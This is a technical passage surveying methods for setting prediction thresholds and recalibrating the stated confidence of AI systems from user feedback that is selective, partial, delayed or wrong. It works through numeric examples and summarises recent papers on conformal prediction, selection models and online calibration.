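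When Qiao and colleagues tested with the wrong probabilities, a doubly robust version was off by 3 percentage points instead of 25. On the shop's data, it was off by 3.7 points instead of 23.

Engineers who can't choose between several models can use them all. In *Conformal Inference for Missing Data under Multiple Robust Learning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) weight the labelled cases so that each candidate model's average prediction over them matches its average over the full dataset. In the coding example, the average p̂ is 10% over all steps but 20% over the labelled ones. To bring the labelled average down to 10%, familiar code must make up 80% of the total weight instead of 40%, which again gives a miss rate of 30%. The method applies such weights to the nonconformity scores and uses the result to set the threshold. With enough data, its coverage reaches the target if any one of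 the models is right.

Labels can also go missing in stages. A user might first decide whether to open the agent's edit and then whether to comment on it. Paul, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025), in *Multiply Robust Conformal Risk Control with Coarsened Data*, show that the main error is then a sum of products, one for each stage. At each stage, either the response model or the outcome model has to be right, so two stages give four working combinations. Their method can also use information that arrives too late for the prediction, such as whether the program's tests passed.

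However, these methods are robust only to errors in the models. They all assume that labels are missing at random given the log. If users respond to the miss itself, adding more models of the same log doesn't help, and all of the methods would still give 30% in the coding example. Paul and colleagues exclude such cases because the data can't determine the answer without further restrictions.

### Selection models

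The economist James Heckman proposed one such restriction in 1979. His model gives every case an unseen inclination to respond, which may be correlated with the outcome, and assumes that the two follow a joint normal distribution. Applied to the nonconformity scores of a robot arm, it implies that

average labelled score = true average + c · λ, where λ = φ(z)/Φ(z).

Here c measures how strongly responding is associated with large scores, φ is the standard normal density, and z is the value at which Φ(z) equals the response rate. The quantity λ is 1.75 at a response rate of 10% and 0.80 at 50%, and it approaches zero as the rate approaches 100%.

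Suppose an interface update makes the feedback button more prominent, which raises the response rate from 10% to 50% but doesn't affect the arm. The average labelled score falls by 0.48 cm, from 1.88 cm to 1.40 cm, while λ falls by about 0.95, so c is about 0.5 cm. At the 50% response rate λ is 0.80, so the true average is 1.40 − 0.5 × 0.80 = 1.0 cm.

The calculation works only if the button affects responses in the way the model assumes. If it instead made everyone five times as likely to respond, whatever the arm had done, the average labelled score would stay at 1.88 cm. The engineers would conclude that c is zero and that the true average is 1.88 cm, when it is 1.0 cm.

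The button is useful because it changes who responds without changing the score. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) warns that estimates from Heckman's model can be poor without a variable that does this. *Poisson Regression under Multivariate Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a related model can work without one, but the proof assumes a normal distribution, which engineers can't check on steps that received no feedback.

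Another kind of variable that can help is one that is related to the outcome but has no effect on responding once the outcome is known. *A Semiparametric Model Approach to Data Integration under Missing Not at Random* (2026) uses such a variable in a model where the log-odds of a response are g(x) − γy. Here y is the outcome, γ is the strength of its effect, and g can be any function of the other recorded variables x. The paper stresses that subject-matter knowledge must justify the choice of variable.

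### Using a grader that users never see

A language model that grades the agent's work could supply such a variable, if users don't see its verdicts. Suppose that among the agent's 1,000 volunteered labels, the grader flags 80% of the misses and 10% of the hits. It also flags 1,320 of the 9,000 silent steps, or 14.7%. If it flags silent misses and hits at the same rates as labelled ones, the share x of silent steps that are misses satisfies

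0.8x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.147.

This gives x = 6.7%, or 600 misses. With the 400 that users reported, the total is 1,000, so the true miss rate is 10%, far below the 30% from weighting.

The grader can be inaccurate, but it must detect reported and unreported misses at the same rate. The rates may differ if users mostly report obvious misses. Suppose the grader detects 80% of the reported misses but only 60% of the unreported ones. It would then flag 1,200 silent steps, and the same calculation would give a miss rate of 8.3% instead of 10%.

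In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) developed this approach for cases where the grader's verdicts may not be informative enough to give a single answer. They compute the lowest and highest averages that fit both the ratings and the verdicts. They tested the approach on 3,300 customer-service conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5, with language models playing customers to simulate who would leave a rating. Using the grader narrowed the range for the average rating from 2.05 points to 0.23, and the midpoint of the narrower range was closer to the truth than estimates from Heckman's model.

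Asking the grader yes-or-no questions about whether the customer's problem was resolved gave narrower ranges than asking it to score the same thing from 1 to 5. The method assumes that the grader's verdicts don't predict who will respond, but telling the grader about the customer's personality made its verdicts more likely to do so. Chen and colleagues therefore also calculate how much the range widens if this assumption is only roughly true.

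### Why ratings alone can't give the answer

Without a variable of this kind, the ratings leave one quantity too many unknown. Let quality, Q, be the share of a system's answers that are good. Let r_pos be the chance that a user rates a good answer and r_neg the chance that a user rates a bad one. If every rating is truthful, a dashboard shows two numbers:

thumbs-up rate = Q · r_pos, and thumbs-down rate = (1 − Q) · r_neg.

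The model has three unknowns but only two equations. For any Q, dividing the thumbs-up rate by Q and the thumbs-down rate by 1 − Q gives response rates that fit the data exactly, as long as neither exceeds 100%. If users give a thumbs-up to 5% of all answers and a thumbs-down to 10%, every row below fits.

| Quality | Good answers that get a rating | Bad answers that get a rating | Ratio of response rates |
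|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16.7% | 14.3% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| 70% | 7.1% | 33.3% | 4.7 |
| 90% | 5.6% | 100% | 18 |

Only outside knowledge can show which row is correct, as with the coding agent's ratings earlier. If engineers knew that users rate 7% of good answers, quality would be 5/7, or 71%. If users rated 10% of good answers, quality would be 50%.

### A test on simulated ratings

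Morandi and Viswanathan tested how much outside knowledge helps. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four language model answers scored by GPT-4. They took 5,000 of the prompts, with their 20,000 answers, and counted an answer as good if it scored at least 7 out of 10. The true share of good answers was 62.5%. They then hid the scores and simulated users who rated only some of the answers.

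They sorted the prompts into 18 topics by text similarity. In each topic, a user rated a good answer with a probability between 2% and 12%. Bad answers were more likely to get a rating, by a factor that varied by topic up to a set maximum. This maximum ranged from 1:1 (no difference) to 30:1 across the experiments.

Their full model estimates quality and both response rates separately for each topic. It is *hierarchical*, which means it treats the topics' values as draws from shared distributions, so ratings from other topics help estimate the values for a topic with few ratings. One version starts with vague assumptions (*weak priors*) about the response rates. The "informed" version assumes that users rate about 7% of good answers and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate a bad one, with considerable room for error in both figures. Neither version makes a strong assumption about quality.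 The table shows how far each estimate was from the true quality, in percentage points.

| Largest ratio | Plain average | Weighting by topic | Full model, weak priors | Full model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3:1 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10:1 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30:1 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

The informed version was off by 4 to 13 points throughout. Morandi and Viswanathan report in their abstract that the plain average was off by 25 to 43 points across the same settings, but their detailed results include much smaller errors when the bias was weak. They also report errors of 22 to 33 points for the models with weak priors, a range that comes from four such models at 10:1. One of the four assumed the same two response rates in every topic and overshot, with an estimate of 85%.

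When response rates did not differ, the informed version did worst because it corrected for a bias that didn't exist. Weighting by topic was nearly exact in this case because its assumption was true.

In 50 repetitions at 10:1, the informed version's 95% interval always contained the true quality, but the intervals were typically 40 points wide and the central estimate was too low in 45 of the 50. A simpler model, which assumed that good and bad answers in the same topic were equally likely to get a rating, gave intervals about 6 points wide that never contained the true quality. The two models predicted the feedback almost equally well, so engineers can't choose between them by how well they fit.

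The informed version's assumptions also matched the simulation closely. It assumed a 7% response rate for good answers, which was the average across the simulated range of 2% to 12%. The test therefore shows how much accurate knowledge helps, but not whether a real operator would have it.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that operators get these values from a dashboard by provisionally assuming that half of all answers are good. With 5% thumbs-up and 10% thumbs-down, that gives a response rate of 10% for good answers and a ratio of 2. These are the values in the 50% row of the earlier table, so the model would tend to estimate a quality of about 50% whatever the true quality. They argue that this isn't circular because they leave wide margins around both values, but the margins only widen the interval and don't move its centre. A small batch of checked answers would be a better source for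 the two values.

Real feedback would be harder to correct in other ways. The simulated users never clicked the wrong button, and they rated about 17% of answers at the 10:1 setting, compared with the 0.5–5% that the paper cites for deployed systems. The paper used GPT-4's scores as the true quality, and these may differ from people's judgements. The analysis also left out almost half of the answers because their prompts didn't fit any topic. The paper proposes rules for detecting when topics or quality change but doesn't test them.

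### Bounds from a range of response ratios

Engineers who can't justify a single ratio may still be able to justify a range. Let k be p_miss/p_hit, the factor by which a miss is more likely than a hit to get a label. With m labelled misses and h labelled hits, the true miss rate is

e = m/(m + k · h).

The coding agent has 400 labelled misses and 600 labelled hits, so 40% of its labelled steps are misses.

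| Ratio k | True miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 11.8% |
| 10 | 6.25% |

If the labels are correct and misses are between 1 and 10 times as likely to get a label, the true miss rate is between 6% and 40%. Sampling error widens the range to about 5.5–43%, and more labels of the same kind would remove only that widening. Knowing k more precisely would help much more. Morandi and Viswanathan cite industry surveys that put the ratio of negative to positive feedback between 1.5 and 6. If k were in that range, the miss rate would be between 10% and 31%. But the surveys describe the feedback people left, so their ratio also depends on how often the products failed.

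The bound fails if k is outside the assumed range. Engineers should also specify whether k applies to all steps together or within each context. Users of this agent label more in unfamiliar code, where misses are more common. Even if misses and hits in the same kind of code were equally likely to get a label, k would be about 1.6 across all steps.

If the ratio is between 1 and 10 within each kind of code, the miss rate is at most 30%. A ratio of 10 would imply 258 misses in familiar code and 182 in unfamiliar code, but users reported 300 misses in unfamiliar code. The minimum is therefore 258 plus 300, or 558 misses, which puts the miss rate between 5.6% and 30%.

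Limits on other quantities work in a similar way. Dominitz and Manski limit the difference between the average outcomes of people who respond and people who don't. Without any limit, a May 2024 poll in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump was consistent with true support from 0.7% to 99.4%, because fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. For the coding agent, if the miss rate on silent steps is no higher than the 40% among labels and at most 35 points lower, the overall rate is between 8.5% and 40%. Another common choice, Tan's marginal sensitivity condition, uses a single factor Λ to limit how much the outcomes of observed and unobserved cases can differ in either direction. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) shows how this condition relates to other models of missing data.

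When engineers can't agree on a range, they can ask how large k would have to be to change their conclusion. *Robustness intervals for competing risks analysis* (2025) develops this idea for medical studies in which some causes of failure are missing. Suppose the engineers conclude that the agent misses more often than its 10% target, and this holds for any k below 6. They then need to judge only whether users could be at least six times as likely to label a miss as to label a hit.

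### Feeding the estimate into an online update

An estimate of k can also correct the threshold as labels arrive. Engineers can run intermittent quantile tracking as usual but multiply every downward step by k, because each labelled hit stands for k times as many steps as a labelled miss. By the same argument that showed where the uncorrected threshold settles, the true miss rate e then settles where

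e/(1 − e) = [α/(1 − α)] · (assumed k/true k).

With a 10% target, this gives the following miss rates.

| | True k = 1 | True k = 3 | True k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed k = 1 | 10% | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| Assumed k = 3 | 25% | 10% | 3.2% |
| Assumed k = 10 | 53% | 27% | 10% |

If misses are too dangerous to risk, the engineers should assume the lowest plausible k and accept larger sets, because a correction that is too strong can do more harm than the original bias. When users are at least as likely to report misses as hits, this means leaving the update uncorrected.

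Response rates also change during deployment. Suppose users grow tired of commenting on unfamiliar code, and p for that code drops from 30% to 10%. If p̂ stays at 30%, each of those labels counts only a third as much as it should. Engineers can refit p̂ on recent data, but a short window makes it noisier and a long one makes it slow to change. They should also calculate p̂ for each step before they know whether a label arrives, as Qiao and colleagues' guarantee requires. Otherwise the model can assign a higher p̂ to a step because the step received a label, and that label then counts too little.

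A small p makes the threshold unstable. With scores between 0 and 1, γ = 0.05 and a target miss rate of 10%, one labelled miss at p = 1% raises the threshold by 4.5, far more than the largest possible score.

The usual remedy is *clipping*, which sets a minimum for p̂. A minimum of 5% would cut that jump to 0.9 and make the variance of updates on such steps about 25 times smaller. But labels from those steps would then get only a fifth of the weight they should. Suppose such steps make up 10% of the total and have a 28% miss rate, while the rest have an 8% miss rate. The true overall miss rate is exactly 10%, but the clipped update behaves as if it were 8.6% and lowers the threshold.

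Clipping distorts a doubly robust update less, because the prediction μ̂ makes up for the weight that clipping removes. If the engineers predict a 25% miss rate on the rarely labelled steps and the correct 8% on the rest, the clipped update behaves as if the overall rate were 9.8%. This still assumes that misses and hits on the rarely labelled steps are equally likely to get labels. Engineers also have few labels from those steps on which to base their prediction.

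## Feedback that is partial, late or wrong

The methods so far treat each response as a complete and correct label that arrives before the next step, but many responses are partial, wrong or late. A user can pick the right document from a list only if the list contains it, a thumbs-down doesn't show what the answer should have been, and a complaint may come weeks after the mistake.

### When users can choose only from what the system offers

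Suppose a search assistant lists every document whose nonconformity score is at most q. If the right document is on the list, the user selects it and the system can record its score. If it isn't, the user reports a failed search, and the system learns only that the score was above q. Researchers call this *semi-bandit feedback*.

Engineers who discard the failed searches will make the lists too short. Suppose the right document was on the list in 92 of 100 searches, and the target miss rate is 10%. If they set the threshold using only the 92 known scores, they would exclude the nine highest. Adding the eight documents that were already missing brings the total to 17 misses in 100. Repeating the calculation with the remaining 83 scores would raise this to about 25.

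*Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) keeps the failed searches by recording each unseen score as equal to the current threshold. In the example, the eight failures then count towards the ten permitted misses, so the engineers can exclude only two more documents. The exact values of the eight scores don't matter, because the right threshold depends on how many scores lie above it, not how far above it they are.

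1. Start with a threshold high enough to include every answer.
2. After each step, record the label's score if the user finds the answer, and the current threshold if not.
3. Find the lowest threshold that would exclude at most a share α of the recorded scores, minus a safety margin.
4. Move to that threshold if it is lower than the current one. Otherwise, stay put.

The threshold never rises, because the system can't tell how far above it the unseen scores lie. The safety margin keeps it from falling too far by chance. At step t of a planned T steps, the margin is √(ln T / t). With T = 10,000 and α = 0.1, the margin exceeds 0.1 for about the first 920 steps, so the system offers every answer during that time. After that, the method aims for a miss rate of α minus the margin, which is 3.2% after 2,000 steps and 7.0% at the end.

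If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − 2/T, the threshold stays at or above its ideal value at every step. Coverage is then at least 90% at each step, not just on average over the long run. The limit on excess caution is much weaker. Over 10,000 steps, it allows average coverage to exceed 90% by about 12 percentage points, which is no restriction because the excess can't be more than 10. Over a million steps, it allows an excess of about 1.5 points.

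Ge and colleagues tested the method over 10,000 steps on three tasks: sorting images into 1,000 classes, finding the right passage among 51, and setting an auction's minimum price as high as possible while still selling the item 90% of the time. Adaptive conformal inference fell short of 90% coverage on all three when it updated its sample of scores only after seeing a label, as did a version of their method without the safety margin. The full method reached the target on every task, and its threshold never fell too low. It also had the best overall performance score, but the score penalised undercoverage 100 times as heavily as overcoverage, which favours a cautious method.

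Updating the threshold directly with shrinking steps also reached 90%, though more slowly. Like quantile tracking, that rule requires only a report of whether the set contained the label, which the user gives either way, so semi-bandit feedback doesn't invalidate its guarantee. However, the step size has to suit the scale of the scores, which engineers may not know in advance. And if users leave after a failed search, the missing reports are all misses, so none of these methods can be used without correcting for who responds.

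### When the cases are not independent draws

A threshold that can't rise causes problems when conditions change. In the earlier example of the cup-carrying arm, a new preference cut coverage from 90% to 35%. Under Ge and colleagues' rule, coverage would stay at 35%.

Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, drop the assumption of independent draws. At each step, their algorithm picks one of K fixed thresholds at random, gradually favouring those that have done well. After a hit, the system has the label and can work out how every threshold would have done. If the candidates are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 cm and the 3 cm threshold misses, the system can still infer that 1 cm and 2 cm would have missed too, but not how 4 cm and 5 cm would have done. The algorithm provisionally scores the 4 cm and 5 cm thresholds higher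 than the ones that missed, so it becomes more likely to try larger sets.

Their guarantee limits how far the miss rate can exceed its target, even if an adversary chooses each case after seeing the system's past choices. But it doesn't ensure small sets. With a 10% target, the loss is 0.19 for a hit and 0.91 for a miss, plus a penalty for set size that shrinks as the planned deployment gets longer. In a very long deployment, including every answer is therefore almost as good as any other choice. Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* that a single loss of this kind gives no separate guarantees for coverage and efficiency.

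Yang and colleagues ran an image-classification test with a target miss rate of 15%, 200 thresholds and 50,000 steps, and changed the scoring function over time. Their method's miss rate approached the target, while the one-way threshold's kept falling. A method that received every label produced the smallest sets. In another test, on predicting the noise from an aircraft wing, the inputs changed a third of the way through. Their method's miss rate stayed below the 10% target, but its sets were larger than those of the method with full feedback.

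Gollapudi and colleagues consider even less informative feedback. A ride-sharing platform asks several drivers about a trip and learns only whether any of them took it. Their algorithm puts a weight on failure, which rises after each failed request and falls after each success, and uses it to balance the risk of failure against the cost of asking more drivers. If the weight passes an upper limit, the platform asks every driver, and if it falls to zero or below, it asks none. Similar algorithms usually clip the weight at these limits, which discards part of the record of past failures. Leaving it unclipped preserves the record, so the success rate approaches its target for any sequence of requests. The guarantee on cost still requires the requests to be drawn independently.

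### When the user says only yes or no

A system may give a single answer and learn only whether it was right. This is called *bandit feedback*, after slot machines, where a player sees only the payout of the machine they chose.

In *Efficient Online Set-valued Classification with Bandit Feedback* (Wang and Qiao, 2024), the system chooses its answer at random with known probabilities. Suppose it sorts photographs of machine parts by type of defect and had a 25% chance of guessing the correct type. If it guesses correctly, the user's "yes" reveals the label, which then counts four times. After a "no", the thresholds don't change. This amounts to intermittent quantile tracking with a separate threshold for each type of defect.

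The chance of seeing a label here depends on the label itself, so the labels are missing not at random. Weighting still works because the system set the probabilities and can compute the right weight for every label it receives. But each type must have some chance of being the guess, and if that chance is very small, the type's threshold becomes unstable, as with any small p.

Wang and Qiao prove that the coverage error for each class shrinks in proportion to 1/√T if the draws are independent, the step size is suitable and every class remains common enough. In tests on three image datasets, coverage approached the 95% target for every class. But each run took about 6,000 batches of 256 images, or roughly 1.5 million yes-or-no answers, far more than a typical user could give.

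A language model can also decline to answer. In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, Lee, Jung and Park (2025) use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to set how confident the model must be before it answers, aiming to limit the share of its answers that are wrong. Their algorithm picks a confidence cut-off at random from 1,000 candidates and uses each rating to evaluate many candidates at once. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.7 and the cut-off is 0.6, so it answers and gets a thumbs-down. The rating applies to every cut-off up to 0.7, because each would have allowed the same answer. If the cut-off had been 0.8, the model would have declined, and nobody would have found out whether its answer was right.

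Sharing ratings this way reduces the bound on regret by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000. The guarantee is still loose. With 30,000 questions, a 5% target and 95% confidence, it allows up to 12.5% of answers to be wrong if the model answers almost everything, and up to about 19% if it answers half.

In a simulated conversation of 15,000 questions with a target error rate of 10%, about 11% of the answers given were wrong, compared with about 19% when the model answered every question. But the average can hide large differences between datasets. Across different mixes of two datasets, the error rate stayed around 16–21% on the harder one and 5–7% on the easier one. When 80% of the questions came from the harder dataset, 13.8% of GPT-5.4's answers were wrong after 60,000 questions. The simulated users rated every answer, which real users rarely do.

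### When every outcome arrives late

A coding agent's edit may look fine until the nightly tests run. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study the case in which every outcome arrives exactly D steps later, where D = 1 is the ordinary case. Each outcome adjusts the requested miscoverage rate, a, for the step that comes D steps later:

a(t + D) = a(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

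With D = 5, the outcome of step 1 affects step 6, whose outcome affects step 11. The method therefore behaves like five separate copies of adaptive conformal inference that take turns. El Halabi and Brandt apply the usual argument to each copy and add up the results. If every copy starts at a = α = 0.1, then

|miscoverage rate − α| ≤ D(0.9 + γ)/(γT).

For γ = 0.05 and T = 10,000, the limit is 0.2 percentage points with no extra delay, 1.9 points with D = 10 and 19 points with D = 100.

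The limit grows this quickly because each copy learns separately. Engineers can instead keep one threshold and update it as each outcome arrives. The argument for quantile tracking then gives a limit of B/(γT) + (2D − 1)/T, where B is the largest possible score. With B = 1 and D = 100, the limit is 2.2 points. The disadvantage is that the threshold overshoots, because after it reaches the right value, delayed outcomes from earlier keep arriving and moving it.

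Neither limit shows whether old outcomes still describe current conditions. El Halabi and Brandt propose checking this with the ratio of the delay D to the memory L of the errors, where L is the number of steps over which the correlation between errors falls to about 37%. If the correlation between neighbouring errors is 0.95 and decays at a constant rate, L is −1/ln(0.95), or 19.5 steps. The correlation is then 0.60 after a delay of 10 steps (a ratio of 0.5) and 0.13 after a delay of 40 steps (a ratio of 2.1).

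The diagnostic was tested in simulations, mostly of 7,000 steps, with delays of up to 40 steps. When the errors themselves persisted from step to step, the ratio predicted the quality of the intervals much better than the delay alone, reducing the scatter in the results by 79%. Large step sizes worked best when the ratio was well below 1, and small ones usually worked best at higher ratios. Labels older than the memory can therefore still help set the average width of the intervals, but they are of little use for following short-term changes. The ratio was less informative when only the typical size of the errors persisted, where it reduced the scatter by 46%, or when conditions switched between two states, where it reduced it by 9–27%.

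The ratio doesn't apply to a single abrupt change, such as a user's new preference. In simulations of such changes, longer delays generally made coverage drop further at first but didn't always prolong the drop, perhaps because the simulations used larger steps for the longest delays. When the average error shifted, discarding old scores sooner usually helped. Coverage recovered faster with the last 100 scores than with the last 250 in 24 of 28 comparisons.

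### When worse mistakes take longer to surface

The labels that have arrived are a fair sample of the steps so far if delays vary independently of the outcome, but not if large errors take longer to discover. Suppose a coding agent makes 1,000 edits. Within a day, tests confirm that 900 are good and expose small mistakes in 50, but the other 50 contain design flaws that take a month to cause trouble. After one day, the miss rate is 50 in 950, or 5.3%, among labelled edits, compared with 10% among all 1,000.

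In a steady deployment, reports about last month's design flaws make up for those still missing from this month, as long as engineers use them to update the threshold. Engineers lose these late reports if they use only recent labels or reset the threshold after retraining. The reports also come too late if engineers count every edit as correct after a week without a complaint.

The simplest remedy is to wait until nearly all the outcomes are in before using any of them. Every step then has the same delay, so the fixed-delay guarantee applies, but the threshold adjusts a month late. Engineers who can't wait that long can use older edits to estimate what share of misses usually appears within a day. Here it is half, so they would count each early miss twice. This gives the right miss rate for the current threshold as long as the pattern of delays doesn't change. But it counts small mistakes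 twice in place of counting the serious ones, so engineers can't tell from it how far the threshold would have to rise to cover a design flaw.

### When the feedback is wrong

Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, the researchers who developed the mirror method, consider reports that turn a hit into a miss or a miss into a hit. Suppose a share f of all reports are wrong, whatever the true outcome. The reported miss rate is then e(1 − f) + (1 − e)f. Quantile tracking settles when this equals α, so the true miss rate is

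e = (α − f)/(1 − 2f).

| Share of reports that are wrong | True miss rate with a 10% target |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 2% | 8.3% |
| 5% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 0% |

A small share of false reports has a large effect because hits outnumber misses nine to one, so most errors are hits reported as misses. If more than 10% of reports are wrong, the threshold climbs without limit, because users report misses on more than 10% of steps even when the sets contain every answer.

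People may make one of these mistakes more often than the other. If they report a share f_hit of hits as misses and a share f_miss of misses as hits, the true miss rate settles at (α − f_hit)/(1 − f_hit − f_miss). With α = 10%, a user who approves half of the misses and rejects 1% of the hits would produce a true miss rate of 18%. Approving misses makes the sets too small, and rejecting hits makes them too large. These effects cancel only if the two kinds of false report are equal in number.

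Wang and colleagues first correct reports that can't be true. If the threshold is at or above the largest possible score, the set contains every answer, so a reported miss must be false and the update treats it as a hit. If the threshold is below zero, the update treats a reported hit as a miss. This keeps the threshold from drifting without limit and doesn't require an estimate of f, but it can't catch false reports while the threshold is between these two limits.

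They correct those by replacing each reported err with

(err − f)/(1 − 2f).

If f, the share of reports that are wrong, is 5%, a reported miss counts as 1.056 and a reported hit as −0.056, and the average of these values equals the true miss rate. The correction requires f to be below 50%, since reports that are wrong half the time carry no information.

To estimate f, the system sets aside some steps as tests. If the target miss rate is 10%, it offers every possible answer on 90% of the test steps, so any miss reported there is false. It offers no answers on the other 10%, so any hit reported there is false. Together, the test steps have a true miss rate of about 10%, so they don't shift the long-run average. Wang and colleagues prove that if false reports are independent and equally likely at every step, the coverage error approaches zero as both the deployment and the test phase get longer.

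That assumption suits a noisy communication channel better than a person. Users make mistakes when a wrong answer looks plausible, and an empty set never looks plausible, so these tests would probably underestimate how often people approve errors. Planted mistakes with known answers would measure this better. Offering every possible action may also be meaningless or unsafe for a robot.

Errors can also come in runs, for example if a user misunderstands a button for a whole afternoon. To handle this, the algorithm tests the feedback at the start of each block of steps and assumes the result holds for the rest of the block. If at most 5 reports in a block of 100 violate this assumption, the long-run error is at most about 5 percentage points.

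In a test on images from 100 classes, the ordinary update far exceeded the 90% coverage target and produced needlessly large label sets. The filter came close to the target with or without the correction.

Feedback from an automated grader can also be wrong. In question-answering tests by Lee and colleagues, the language model that rated the answers disagreed with human annotators on 8.3% of about 4,300 answers. That is almost as high as the 10% error rate that some of the tests aimed for.

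### Matching everyday feedback to a method

Everyday responses often combine several of these problems. A veto, for instance, gives only part of the answer and may be mistaken. The table lists a starting point for each kind of response. Each starting point also needs a correction for who responds, unless people respond to every step or the system randomly chooses which steps to ask about.

| Feedback | What it reveals | What it hides | Where to start |
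|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The action the person preferred | Whether a better action existed, and whether they would have corrected other steps | Intermittent quantile tracking, with an estimated p |
| Choice from a list | The right answer, if it was listed | The right answer, if it wasn't | A threshold that only falls if conditions are stable; otherwise quantile tracking or random choice among thresholds |
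| Approval click | That the person let the output through | Whether they checked it | Correction for false reports, using planted mistakes to estimate how often people miss an error |
| Veto | That the person rejected this answer | What the right answer was | Bandit methods, to set the confidence needed before answering |
| Edit | The preferred version of the part they changed | Whether they checked the rest, and whether they changed an error or a matter of taste | A full label for the changed part and no label for the rest |
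| Later complaint | That an earlier output caused a problem | Mistakes that nobody has noticed or traced back | A fixed waiting period, followed by the delayed update |

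## Recalibrating the stated confidence of language models

A coding agent may report a probability instead of a set, such as a 90% chance that its edit is correct. Since there is no set to widen after a miss, engineers learn a correction that makes each stated probability more accurate, and revise that correction as outcomes arrive.

### Histogram correction and Platt scaling

The simplest correction replaces a stated confidence with how often the event happened after similar earlier forecasts. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2023) gives the example of a model whose forecast falls between 0.7 and 0.8. If the event happened 85% of the time after earlier forecasts in that range, the corrected forecast is 0.85. An *online histogram* does this for every confidence band and updates a band's average after each outcome. It can correct any pattern of errors across the bands,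 but it learns each band separately, so with ten bands and 20 labels, it has an average of two labels per band.

*Platt scaling* needs fewer labels because it has only two numbers to learn. It works on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b.

A value of a between 0 and 1 pulls overconfident forecasts towards 50%, and b moves all forecasts up or down. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.7, a stated 90% becomes 60% and a stated 70% becomes 43%. If a is negative, the correction reverses the forecasts. In one simulation by Gupta and Ramdas, the inputs drifted until the model's predictions were the opposite of the truth, and the correction came to reverse them.

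The online version adjusts a and b after every outcome. In a simple form with a step size of 0.1, a failure at a corrected confidence of 60% lowers b by 0.06, and a success raises it by 0.04. These steps cancel out when 60% of such answers are right. Gupta and Ramdas use a faster update and prove that, for any sequence of outcomes, the gap between its total prediction loss and that of the best fixed a and b grows at most logarithmically with the number of outcomes.

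That guarantee is relative, so if no a and b fit the data well, the corrected forecasts can still be badly calibrated. Gupta and Ramdas therefore apply a histogram to the output of Platt scaling. The combination had the lowest calibration error in all their experiments. In one, they predicted which bank customers would open a savings product as the customers' average age gradually rose.

They also give a version with an absolute guarantee, which chooses at random between neighbouring forecasts so that a hostile opponent can't exploit them. With ten bands, its expected calibration error is at most 0.05 + 20/√T after T outcomes. This bound is 0.25 after 10,000 outcomes and 0.07 after a million, so the guarantee offers little assurance to engineers who have a few hundred labels.

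### How MARGIN corrects each model's confidence

*MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026), a study from the telecoms company Ericsson, considers a coordinator that gives the same task to several language models and chooses among their answers. One model's stated confidence of 90% may deserve less trust than another's 70%, so the method learns a separate correction for each model.

1. Sort the model's stated confidence into one of three equal bands: low, middle or high.
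2. For each band, keep a running average of the model's accuracy and another of its stated confidence. After each outcome, an average keeps 96% of its old value and takes 4% from the new one. An accuracy of 0.60 rises to 0.616 after a right answer and falls to 0.576 after a wrong one.
3. Divide the average accuracy by the average stated confidence. If these are 0.60 and 0.90, the factor is 0.67. A new claim of 0.90 then becomes 0.60, and a claim of 0.75 in the same band becomes 0.50.
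4. If the band has few outcomes, pull its factor towards the model's overall factor. A band with n outcomes gets a weight of n/(n + 100).
5. Add up the corrected confidence of all the models that gave the same answer, and choose the answer with the highest total.

Suppose the model's overall factor in step 4 is 0.85. If the high band has only 25 outcomes, its own factor of 0.67 gets a weight of 20%. The blended factor is 0.81, so a stated confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.73. After 300 outcomes, the weight is 75%, and the same stated confidence becomes 0.64. Before any outcomes arrive, the factor is 1, so the stated confidence doesn't change.

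### Unequal updates and unequal reporting

It might seem prudent to make the tracked accuracy fall faster after a failure than it rises after a success. Armstrong proves that this gives the wrong answer even when nothing changes over time. If θ is the true accuracy, u is the update rate after a success and d is the rate after a failure, the tracked accuracy settles on average at

uθ / (uθ + d(1 − θ)).

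With θ = 0.60, u = 0.04 and d = 0.08, the average upward and downward movements cancel when the tracked accuracy is 43%. This balance point equals the true accuracy only if u and d are the same.

Unequal reporting has the same effect. If users rate a share r_pos of successes and r_neg of failures, the accuracy among rated tasks is

r_pos θ / (r_pos θ + r_neg(1 − θ)).

Rating failures ten times as often as successes therefore distorts the average as much as moving it ten times as far after each failure. This bias made the coding agent with 90% accuracy look 47% accurate in its users' ratings.

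When update rates and reporting rates both differ between successes and failures, the formula contains the products u × r_pos and d × r_neg, and the bias disappears if these are equal. If engineers knew that users rate failures ten times as often as successes, they could set u to 0.04 and d to 0.004. Armstrong didn't test this correction, and it depends on an accurate estimate of the ratio. A wrong ratio can make calibration much worse. In one of Armstrong's tests, where every outcome was visible, updating four times as fast after failures as after successes raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.03 to 0.27.

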